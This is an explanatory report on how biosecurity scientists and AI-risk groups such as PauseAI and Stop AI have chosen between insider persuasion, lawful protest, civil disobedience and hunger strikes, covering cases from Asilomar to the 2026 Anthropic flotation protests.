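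In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. He postponed the experiment. By 1974 other laboratories were learning to join DNA from different species. That April Berg gathered seven scientists at MIT, and in July they published a letter asking for a moratorium on some of this "recombinant DNA" work until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone complied, though many scientists protested.

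The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines the following year.

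Asilomar became the model for scientific self-regulation, but the scientists involved had motives besides caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how a single gene-transfer experiment both alarmed scientists about public health and encouraged entrepreneurs. Researchers who wanted to use the technique had good reason to write rules they could accept before Congress wrote stricter ones. Some later thought they had been too cautious, including James Watson, who came to regret signing the letter. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) begins with Berg reluctant to say whether he regretted it too.

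Flu researchers tried something similar in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu, so that it could spread between ferrets. In January, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. The Independent reported that they insisted their laboratories were safe but acknowledged the public's fear of an accidental or deliberate release. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Fouchier and Kawaoka had promoted the idea with Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

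The pause lasted a year, and the flu researchers largely decided for themselves when to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that experienced professionals had by then analysed the risks carefully. The letter that ended it, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, argued that the benefits of studying a virus able to spread between mammals outweighed the risks, because one might emerge in nature anyway. This may be right, but the researchers who made the judgement also wanted to resume their work. A month later, the American government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

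The most recent warning was about mirror bacteria, which no one had yet built. Their proteins, DNA and other molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues argued that such bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Kate Adamala was among those who had worked towards it, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

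Nineteen months later the American government banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. That was quick, but it was an easy case because no company sold mirror bacteria and few scientists needed them for their careers. Flu virologists, by contrast, had whole laboratories devoted to the work that critics wanted to stop.

### Cambridge and Boston

People who live near laboratories have also wanted a say. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years, supported them. The city council held crowded hearings that summer, asked for a three-month halt to such work, and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board included a nurse who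 was also a nun and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of its members worked in the field.

After months of testimony, the board decided that the research could go ahead with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The council made these precautions law in February 1977. Residents had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, but they could have decided otherwise, and Harvard had waited for their decision. Opponents in Cambridge therefore had less reason to occupy a site than those at Seabrook, where federal regulators had overridden the local votes.

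In Boston, residents had to go to court over a laboratory that would handle the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola. Boston University won federal money in 2003 to build it in a densely populated part of the city next to Roxbury, a largely Black neighbourhood. Residents and environmental lawyers challenged the safety reviews in state and federal courts. In 2007 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that the state's review was inadequate, and a panel of the National Research Council found the federal review neither sound nor credible. The building was ready in 2008, but research at the highest containment level did not begin until 2018, after NIH had done a new assessment and judges had accepted it.

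The residents eventually lost, but they got a ten-year delay and a much more careful assessment without breaking the law, which is more than most sit-downs and fence-cuttings at nuclear sites achieved.

### The gain-of-function dispute

Scientists split openly in the summer of 2014. American government laboratories had just mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Its founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the molecular biologist Richard Ebright. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the work was essential for understanding how diseases spread and that existing laboratories could do it safely. Fouchier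 and Kawaoka were among its supporters. Both groups wanted a meeting modelled on Asilomar.

The argument was over what people now call gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The term causes trouble because virologists apply it to a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) explains. Supporters say the research helps to identify dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics reply that safer methods could provide most of this knowledge, and that one accident could kill millions.

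They disagreed widely about how likely an accident was. Lipsitch and a colleague, Thomas Inglesby, estimated that a year's work on transmissible, virulent flu in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier put the risk from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. A conference seems unlikely to settle a disagreement this large.

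The Cambridge Working Group won a pause in funding within three months, but not lasting limits. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The first Trump administration ended the pause in 2017 and set up a panel to vet the riskiest proposals. The panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*.

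Covid-19 made the dispute far more bitter, because some scientists suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money, while others thought it had spread from animals sold at a market. Ebright and the geneticist Bryce Nickels, both of Rutgers University, became two of the most outspoken supporters of the laboratory theory. Nickels also helped to found Biosafety Now, which tries to rally the public behind tighter limits on such research. The group uses ordinary advocacy, such as petitions and lobbying, but has the more radical aim of taking oversight away from the agencies that fund the research.

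### The complaint to Rutgers

In March 2024 a dozen scientists asked Rutgers to investigate Ebright and Nickels. The two had compared fellow researchers to Nazi war criminals and Pol Pot, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2024). The complaint said they had broken the university's rules on free expression with "provably false" and often defamatory posts, some of which could endanger scientists. The evolutionary biologist Kristian Andersen, who organised the complaint, called their posts a daily harassment campaign. A columnist for the Los Angeles Times (2024), who thought the evidence for an animal origin almost overwhelming, wrote that the two had accused scientists of fraud, perjury and even murder.

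The two professors' defenders saw the complaint as an attempt to punish critics. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Science Magazine Reaches New Low, Defames Their Critics* fiercely attacks the magazine's coverage. It quotes the New York Times columnist Zeynep Tufekci, who said that the complainants had themselves engaged in years of harassment. Alison Young, a journalism professor who has written a book on the pandemic, thought the complainants' behaviour on social media deserved coverage too.

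Both sides had a point. A false accusation of murder can do harm, and it makes a scientist's job more dangerous whatever the merits of the argument about virology. But an employer is a poor judge of a scientific dispute, and a complaint by the people being criticized may also frighten more polite critics. Climate groups rely on nonviolence codes, whereas these scientists asked a university to apply its rules on speech. This was among the field's worst internal fights over tactics, and the conduct at issue was a stream of insults and accusations.

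Despite the complaint, both men were still at Rutgers in September 2025, and Ebright has testified to both houses of Congress, according to Carolina Journal. Nickels had also worked briefly for NIH as an adviser on gain-of-function policy.

### American policy since May 2025

President Trump issued an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function" research in May 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called a laboratory accident the likely cause of Covid-19 and criticized earlier policies for lacking enforcement. NIH stopped considering new grants for such work and, in July, suspended 40 existing projects. Even critics of the research disliked the list of suspended projects. Britschgi reported that it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, but almost no virology. Ebright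 accused NIH's virology staff of protecting their own projects. In August NIH dropped Nickels and another critic it had hired, Edward Hammond, and in September the government missed its deadline for a permanent policy.

The policy finally appeared on 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026) will no longer fund research that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes if the research could also seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more transmissible and making it resistant to treatment. Proposals that might fall under the ban go to a single independent review body. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for research in "countries of concern". It does not ban privately funded experiments or restrict most purely computational work.

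Nickels had told Britschgi that the arguments inside NIH were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on grounds of national security. The policy allows a faster review for security reasons, within 30 days, but no exemption. The review body must publish a report every year, though it can leave out sensitive details.

Microbiologists objected immediately. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) said that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, worried that officials could interpret the wording in ways that were "too permissive" or "too restrictive"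 (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

Much still depends on how agencies apply it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects it has already flagged on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Guidance was due by 17 November, but Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, whose latest entry is from 16 November, still listed it as something for institutions to watch for. NIH has also drafted a replacement for the guidelines that followed Asilomar, and public comment on the draft closed in October. NIH (2026) wants the new rules to cover all biohazards, not just recombinant DNA.

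The ban is the critics' biggest victory, but it isn't a clear success for persuasion from within. Many of their colleagues remain unconvinced. A president who blamed a laboratory for the pandemic imposed the ban, after twelve years in which scientists had failed to agree.

### Information hazards

The boundary that people in biosecurity defend strongly concerns what they may disclose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for true information whose spread could enable harm. A method for making a virus more dangerous is an obvious example. People in the field therefore learn to ask who might misuse a result before they publish it, to report a weakness privately to someone who can fix it, and to avoid speculating in public about how an attacker might proceed. They also learn to consult others first, because a secret held by many people will get out if even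 one of them wrongly thinks publication is harmless and releases it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

The main argument for these norms is that nobody can take back information once it is published. Biology also seems to favour attackers in some cases, since a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute even when everything goes well. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, used this reasoning to oppose an American programme to find unknown animal viruses and test which might infect people. He feared that a public list of the most dangerous viruses would help terrorists more than vaccine makers. The government ended the programme early, in 2023.

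The norms are difficult to apply, however. In December 2011 the American government asked two journals to publish the main conclusions of the H5N1 studies without details that could help someone replicate them, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) reported that the researchers hoped to use their pause to agree on which details to withhold and how to give them to scientists who needed them. Nobody found a workable way to do this, and both papers appeared in full after the advisory board changed its mind in March.

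In the same dispute, perhaps the closest thing to a threat of civil disobedience in the field's history came from a scientist who wanted to publish. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal. In April 2012 he said he would send it without one, although he risked prison. He soon backed down, applied under protest and got the licence.

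Critics of the norms also complain more generally that secrecy protects institutions as well as the public. In 2004 three Boston University researchers caught tularemia, a serious bacterial disease, from samples in their laboratory. The public heard about it only in January 2005, when the university was seeking approval for its high-containment laboratory. The news could have been useful to neighbours and would not have helped a terrorist. Lipsitch gave the Biden administration's 2024 policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

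The two kinds of secret can often be separated. Residents need to know which pathogens a laboratory handles, who approved the work and what has gone wrong there, and they can usually learn this without learning how to make anything dangerous. But scientists and officials decide what to withhold, and they have an interest in keeping more secret than safety requires.

### The people who pulled up crops

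Activists have been much more willing to attack genetically modified crops. Campaigners against these crops feared that engineered organisms would spread, harm wildlife or make people ill, and they objected to corporate control of farming. Their movement is separate from biosecurity, although both worry about organisms escaping.

In April 1987 a Californian company prepared to spray strawberry plants with "ice-minus" bacteria, altered so that they no longer helped frost to form. This would be the first authorised outdoor release of a genetically modified organism in the United States. Intruders uprooted most of the plants the night before, but staff replanted them and went ahead. A month later someone uprooted potato plants in a similar trial by the University of California. The sabotage did little to delay the research, but lawsuits by the activist Jeremy Rifkin had already held up outdoor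 trials for years.

Greenpeace acted more openly in Britain. In July 1999 its director there, Lord Melchett, and 27 others cut down part of a trial of modified maize in Norfolk, in daylight, and the police arrested them on the spot. They told the court they had been protecting neighbouring crops from the pollen. In September 2000 a jury acquitted all of them of criminal damage. By then British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own products, and companies were losing interest in growing the crops in Britain. Shoppers' distrust explains both changes better than the attack does, but the trial brought the campaign much publicity.

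In August 2013 several hundred protesters broke into a field in the Philippines and trampled a trial of Golden Rice, a variety modified to supply vitamin A, which many poor children lack. The field was one of several, so the researchers lost little data. In 2021 the Philippines approved the rice for growing, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024 after a lawsuit by farmers' groups and Greenpeace. Litigation had again achieved more for opponents than destroying crops.

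The British writer Mark Lynas pulled up genetically modified crops in the 1990s, and in January 2013 he apologised for it at a farming conference in Oxford. While writing about climate change he had learned to rely on the scientific consensus, and he realised that he was ignoring a similar consensus on the safety of modified food. Once he changed his mind about the facts, he no longer had a case for the tactics. His critics answered that safety had never been their only objection, since they also opposed patents on seeds and the power of large companies. That is fair, but those objections apply less to Golden Rice, whose developers planned to let poor farmers save and replant the seed free of charge.

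### Why no one blockades the laboratories

Access to decision-makers is the usual explanation for biosecurity's restraint, but it can't be the whole explanation. Berg could call a meeting and get a moratorium, and Keim could negotiate directly with the scientists whose papers his board wanted to censor. Like the Pugwash scientists, they had influence that they might have lost if they were arrested. But James Hansen had access too, and he still let the police arrest him over a pipeline. The residents of Roxbury never had access, and Nickels and Hammond lost theirs in August 2025 and then complained to journalists and on social media.

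Another explanation is that public health depends on the likely targets. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses help to develop vaccines and tests, and a break-in could release the viruses the intruders feared. Animal rights activists ran a similar risk in 1989, when they raided laboratories at the University of Arizona and took mice, some of them infected with a parasite that makes people ill. These are very good reasons not to sabotage a virology laboratory, but weaker reasons not to sit down outside its gate or in the lobby of an agency that funds the work. The Arizona raid also shows that a laboratory's medical value doesn't protect it from activists who care enough about another cause.

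Fear of spreading hazardous information probably discourages leaks more than it discourages protests. A document leaked from a biology lab might help a terrorist, so a responsible insider has to be more careful than the Spies for Peace, who exposed a bunker. Some leaks are still safe. In 2021 DRASTIC, a group of amateur and professional researchers looking into the origins of Covid-19, published a leaked grant proposal for work on bat coronaviruses. The public learned from it who had proposed which experiments, and it became important evidence in the argument over whether the virus came from a lab in Wuhan. A blockade would disclose even less, because protesters can object to an experiment without describing how to do it.

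The main reason seems to be that biosecurity lacks a mass membership. Blocking a road or filling a jail takes thousands of people, and biosecurity has mainly recruited specialists. The laboratories are out of sight, and the experiments are hard for outsiders to understand. The Boston case supports this explanation, because the danger there had a known location and local opposition formed quickly.

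It is still puzzling that Covid-19 did not start a mass movement against risky virology, since it killed millions of people and polls have found that most Americans think it came from a laboratory. Much of the anger was instead expressed through party politics, where it became part of older quarrels over lockdowns, vaccines and China. People who blamed virologists could vote for politicians who promised to stop them, and one of those politicians was elected in 2024.

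## Where do AI risk groups draw the line, and why did they split?

Like the biosecurity specialists, most people who feared advanced AI first tried to persuade the people developing it. They took jobs at AI companies, wrote papers for research institutes and advised officials. Morgan (2026) calls this the "insider approach" and notes that its followers were cautious about public campaigning partly because they worried about not being taken seriously.

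They had good reasons for it. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, so winning over a few executives might matter more than winning over thousands of voters. Much safety research also needs access to the newest models, which the companies control. The companies' leaders seemed persuadable too. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

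Some insiders sought formal power as well as informal influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field's research, committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and the foundation's director joined OpenAI's board. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its rivals hurried to catch up. Some people outside the companies concluded that the insiders were not slowing AI development.

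### PauseAI's rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter asking companies to pause the development of more powerful AI, and the group took its name from that idea. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

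PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, most experts and most of the public are already worried, but companies and countries are racing to build the most powerful AI first. If that is right, a company has little reason to stop alone, so campaigners need governments to stop all of them together, and for that they need legislators to meet them.

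PauseAI wrote its protest code with that audience in mind. "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message and jeopardize our cause," the group tells participants, who also promise to avoid verbal aggression, obey the law and cooperate with the police. They must avoid doing or saying anything that might damage the movement's reputation, and report anyone who breaks the code. Under the heading "Action over doom", PauseAI asks them to concentrate on solutions. The group counts property damage as violence and does not let volunteers trespass, block gates or chain themselves to doors, which makes it stricter than the Sierra Club has been since 2017.

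Elmore told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that the group also vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being associated with extreme views. She described its lobbying as "democratic change through democratic means". But the group can vet only people who want a role, and anyone could join PauseAI's public chat server. A man later accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted there, although Elmore said he never had an official role.

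### The split

In February 2024 Elmore and Sam Kirchner co-organised a PauseAI protest at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, ran a small group called No AGI (PauseAI, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Through PauseAI, Kirchner met Guido Reichstadter, a father of two from Miami. Reichstadter had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022 and, two months later, spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

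The two men wanted to break the law openly, which PauseAI did not allow. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The men founded Stop AI in 2024. Morgan's account emphasizes the belief in civil resistance that drew them together more than their removal. The two accounts are compatible, and Kirchner might have left anyway, since he already had his own group.

Stop AI differed from PauseAI in its aims as well as its tactics. PauseAI's halt would end once someone showed how to build advanced AI safely. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, because it thinks no experiment could prove that a system smarter than people would stay safe. In its written proposal, it asks governments to destroy every model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. This difference probably made the quarrel over tactics harder to settle. Campaigners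 who think safe AI is possible will eventually need the companies' researchers to build it, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with those researchers that Stop AI lacked.

Stop AI also thought there was very little time. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher who joined the group's protests, said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. The proposal argues that it is acceptable for campaigners to expect AGI too early, but not too late. If five years pass without it, "then that is fine". This overlooks the fact that if nothing has happened by 2029, people will be less inclined to believe the next warning, including warnings from groups that never gave a date. PauseAI's members could reasonably object that Stop AI was risking their credibility as well as its own.

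### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Stop AI's proposal contains two plans. In the first, peaceful protest and civil disobedience spread until 3.5% of the population is taking part, or about 12 million people in the United States. The group takes this threshold from research on movements that overthrew governments. In the second, "a small group of people" repeatedly barricades AI offices and data centres, which Stop AI thinks could "very easily" halt the development of AGI. It cites Just Stop Oil as proof that barricades work with far less than 1% of the public involved. But the history of Labour's promise on oil licences suggests that Just Stop Oil probably deserves only part of the credit for it.

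The Committee of 100 had the same difficulty in 1961. It never settled whether it wanted publicity or enough people to overwhelm the state. Stop AI was much smaller, and most of its core members had once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED. Its lawful protest outside OpenAI in January 2025, where it promised only to hold signs, had 18 people, according to the group's event page.

Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI began in September 2024. According to a trial notice from the group, members obstructed the road in front of one office on 12 September and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. The organisers planned to return after each arrest until a court held them in custody. They would then plead necessity, arguing that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

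On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters. He and others sat in front of them until police removed some of the protesters. The offices were closed because it was a Saturday. Even on a weekday a locked door would not have stopped much, because AI companies train their models in distant data centres and many employees can work from home. One of Stop AI's organisers took a more modest view than the proposal, and thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to it, but that stopping AI would take many other communities acting together.

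The group did get attention. In November 2025, a defence investigator walked onto a San Francisco stage and served Altman with a subpoena to testify at the protesters' trial, which Reichstadter credits to the blockades. A jury later convicted Kaufmyn of trespass and other offences, according to the San Francisco District Attorney.

Some of the sharpest criticism of Stop AI came from people who also feared AI. The group's press release announcing its October 2024 blockade put the chance of AGI causing human extinction above 99%. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that hardly any experts believed this and that the claim would make the group easy to dismiss. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it has supplied many of the field's researchers and donors. One sympathetic reader pointed out that PauseAI supporters would have to explain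 that they agreed with Stop AI about the danger but not about the number. Another reader, citing Extinction Rebellion, answered that disagreeing with experts doesn't generally seem to stop an organisation from succeeding. Extinction Rebellion did recruit well at first, but it had the support of wide scientific agreement that human activity was warming the planet.

Stop AI had lost both its founders by the end of 2025. Reichstadter left in August during internal disputes, though Stop AI says it removed him, and the group expelled Kirchner in November after he assaulted a colleague. A new leader, Matthew Hall, had begun to broaden the message because he thought people who were too frightened would shut down. The group now talks about job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons as well as extinction. Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group. Stop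 AI remains committed to civil disobedience and still rules out violence.

### The argument over hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted the company to stop developing dangerous AI and use its resources to end the AI race, and he wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He left a letter asking Amodei for a meeting and said he would fast until he got one.

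Within days Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi fainted and stopped after about a week, on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Sheremet continued for a time. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days and did not get the meeting he wanted.

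A hunger strike is legal and doesn't block anyone's way, so taking a side in the dispute that had divided PauseAI and Stop AI did not determine what people should think of it. On LessWrong, a forum where many of the field's ideas first appeared, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, most critics admired the strikers' courage but thought they were making a mistake, mainly for strategic reasons. A hunger strike can work when the public already considers the demand just, because a target who refuses then looks cruel. Few people in 2025 thought that Anthropic had a duty to close its main business, and they would not learn why AI was dangerous from seeing a man starve outside its offices.

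Some critics also thought the threat was either empty or wrong. They argued that the companies could outwait strikers who were not prepared to die, and that strikers who were prepared to die would be throwing away lives that could do more good in other ways. One commenter replied that he would gladly accept death for a small reduction in the risk of human extinction and that the arithmetic was trivial. Others wanted a firm rule against such reasoning, because a desperate person could use it to justify almost any self-destruction. One user reported a post about Reichstadter's strike to the moderators, fearing it would encourage imitators.

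The rule against martyrdom seems sensible. Sacrificing a life makes sense only if the death would lower the risk, and someone who is exhausted, frightened and hungry is badly placed to judge whether it would.

Trazzi answered some of these points. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing the most advanced models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. He had not asked DeepMind to shut down. DeepMind would have given up almost nothing by making this promise, since the others were unlikely to agree, and campaigners could have quoted it. A critic objected that the promise would be worthless because the others were unlikely to agree, and that Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to call for government action. Trazzi also said that passers-by who worked for Google, DeepMind and Meta had offered their support.

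Reichstadter had another reason for choosing Anthropic, which many people in the field considered the most careful of the leading companies. Many of its staff worried about safety, and a man fasting at the entrance might start arguments among them that would never start at a company that cared less. On a video call with Sheremet, he told the story of Abraham, who bargained with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people lived there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

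Elliot Callender, who began fasting at the same building on 23 November 2026, seems to have planned his strike more carefully. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Several were far out of reach, including a ratified treaty to halt AI research, but Anthropic could meet one on its own by adding a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" to all its products. The company had already told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so Callender was asking it to tell its customers something similar, more bluntly.

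He would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set in advance, or if he decided his time was better spent on something else. These conditions make the strike safer, but by the critics' logic they also make it weaker, because Anthropic knows he doesn't intend to fast to the death. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days. Davis reported that on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him around a table laid with empty plates.

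### Marches and sit-ins

After his fast, Trazzi helped to organise a more conventional protest, the Stop the AI Race march, in March 2026. Nearly 200 people rallied outside Anthropic and then walked to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Futurism, they wanted Amodei to commit publicly to pausing development. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Reichstadter and members of both PauseAI and Stop AI took part. Because the march was lawful, PauseAI's members could join without breaking their code, and it required no concession from the others.

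The arrests that summer came at a protest organised by QuitGPT, which campaigns against OpenAI's products, and the climate group Sunrise Movement. On 10 August more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office, and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future". After two hours the police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). One student talked about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' money in elections, but did not mention extinction.

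Sunrise brought experience that the AI groups lacked and members already used to the idea of arrest, but it also had its own priorities. A law limiting data centres' water use and companies' political donations would address many of the students' concerns while still letting the companies build the systems that PauseAI and Stop AI fear most.

The older groups' concerns were more prominent on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest stock market flotation ever. More than 100 people rallied at its headquarters, and many of them wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had said in its paperwork for the sale that its technology had passed a threshold at which it needed precautions against recursive self-improvement. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, and gave them tickets and a court date (Pho, 2026, *S.F.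 protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Stop AI members stayed afterwards with their signs. Whatever had happened in August 2025, Reichstadter was again protesting alongside the group he had founded.

### Staying or leaving

Employees of AI companies face a similar choice between persuasion and obstruction, but they can resign instead of blocking the entrance. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading companies, in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

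Employees who stay at AI companies can argue that someone has to test the models, that they can object before a dangerous release, and that the company would replace them with people who worry less. Those who leave can answer that staying helps the company compete and reassures a public that might otherwise be more alarmed. Money makes it harder for employees to judge fairly whether to stay, especially at Anthropic, where the flotation has just made many of them rich on paper.

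The record of people leaving AI companies doesn't clearly favour either side. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety research, which added another competitor to the race. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could warn people about AI, and protesters on both sides of the PauseAI split now quote him. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left Anthropic in 2022 to do research for policymakers on how AI can escape human control. After a few years he decided that there was plenty of research but too few people explaining it to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", and two months later he was in the crowd outside its offices, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco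 Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

People who leave one at a time can speak freely, but the company can usually replace them. Replacing many people at once would be harder. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included members with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to quit unless he came back, and he returned within five days. This was a serious defeat for the strategy of seeking power inside the companies. It also showed that employees could force a company to reverse a major decision, although they used that power to protect its chief executive. Paul Berg's 1974 moratorium worked for a similar reason, since nearly everyone able to do the experiments stopped at once.

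Bengio's advice complicates the protesters' strategy. Trazzi had hoped that a hunger striker would prompt Anthropic's safety-minded employees to argue with their managers. If those employees follow Bengio's advice and leave, they may strengthen the protests, but fewer people who are likely to listen to the protesters will remain at the company.

### Signs of influence

PauseAI has access to legislators. In April 2026 Elmore was in Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. Such meetings show that politicians or their staff are willing to listen, presumably partly because the group has a reputation for acting lawfully, but no bill or vote has yet been traced to the meetings. PauseAI's funding is weaker evidence of its reach, because much of the money comes from people who already agreed with it. Its largest single donor is the Future of Life Institute,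 which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Attendance has grown more clearly, from 18 people at Stop AI's lawful protest in January 2025 to nearly 200 at the march in March 2026 and about 1,000 at PauseAI's rally that November. Even the last figure is far below the 12 million people in Stop AI's plan. It is hard to say how much of the growth the groups caused, because AI became far more powerful and prominent in the same period.

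Public opinion was on the AI risk groups' side before they had done much. Stop AI's proposal cites polls from 2023 in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. PauseAI was then a few months old, and Stop AI did not exist. The groups needed people to care enough to act, and joining a protest takes much more commitment than answering a poll.

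Hunger strikes and arrests have attracted journalists. Business Insider and The Verge covered Reichstadter's fast, and the subpoena made national news. The companies have been much less responsive. Morgan found that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded by the end of Reichstadter's strike. Anthropic also did not immediately answer questions about Callender's hunger strike, and OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked about the blockades. Anthropic's warnings to investors resemble the protesters' own, but the protests may not have prompted them, since Amodei had already signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, the month PauseAI began.

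## How did AI risk groups respond to threats and violence by individuals?

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether to break the law, but both forbid violence and tell their followers not even to joke about it. In November 2025 Stop AI had to enforce that rule against one of its founders. Five months later both groups had to explain their contact with a man whom prosecutors accuse of trying to kill Sam Altman.

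### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

On Sunday 16 November 2025, Stop AI's organisers met to plan a demonstration and argued about the wording of its message. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did, and Kirchner walked out. Hall says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kirchner was apologetic the next morning, but Hall remembers him saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". This account comes from Hall and from Wynd Kaufmyn, who went with Hall to hospital but did not see the assault. Kirchner disappeared before any reporter could get his side.

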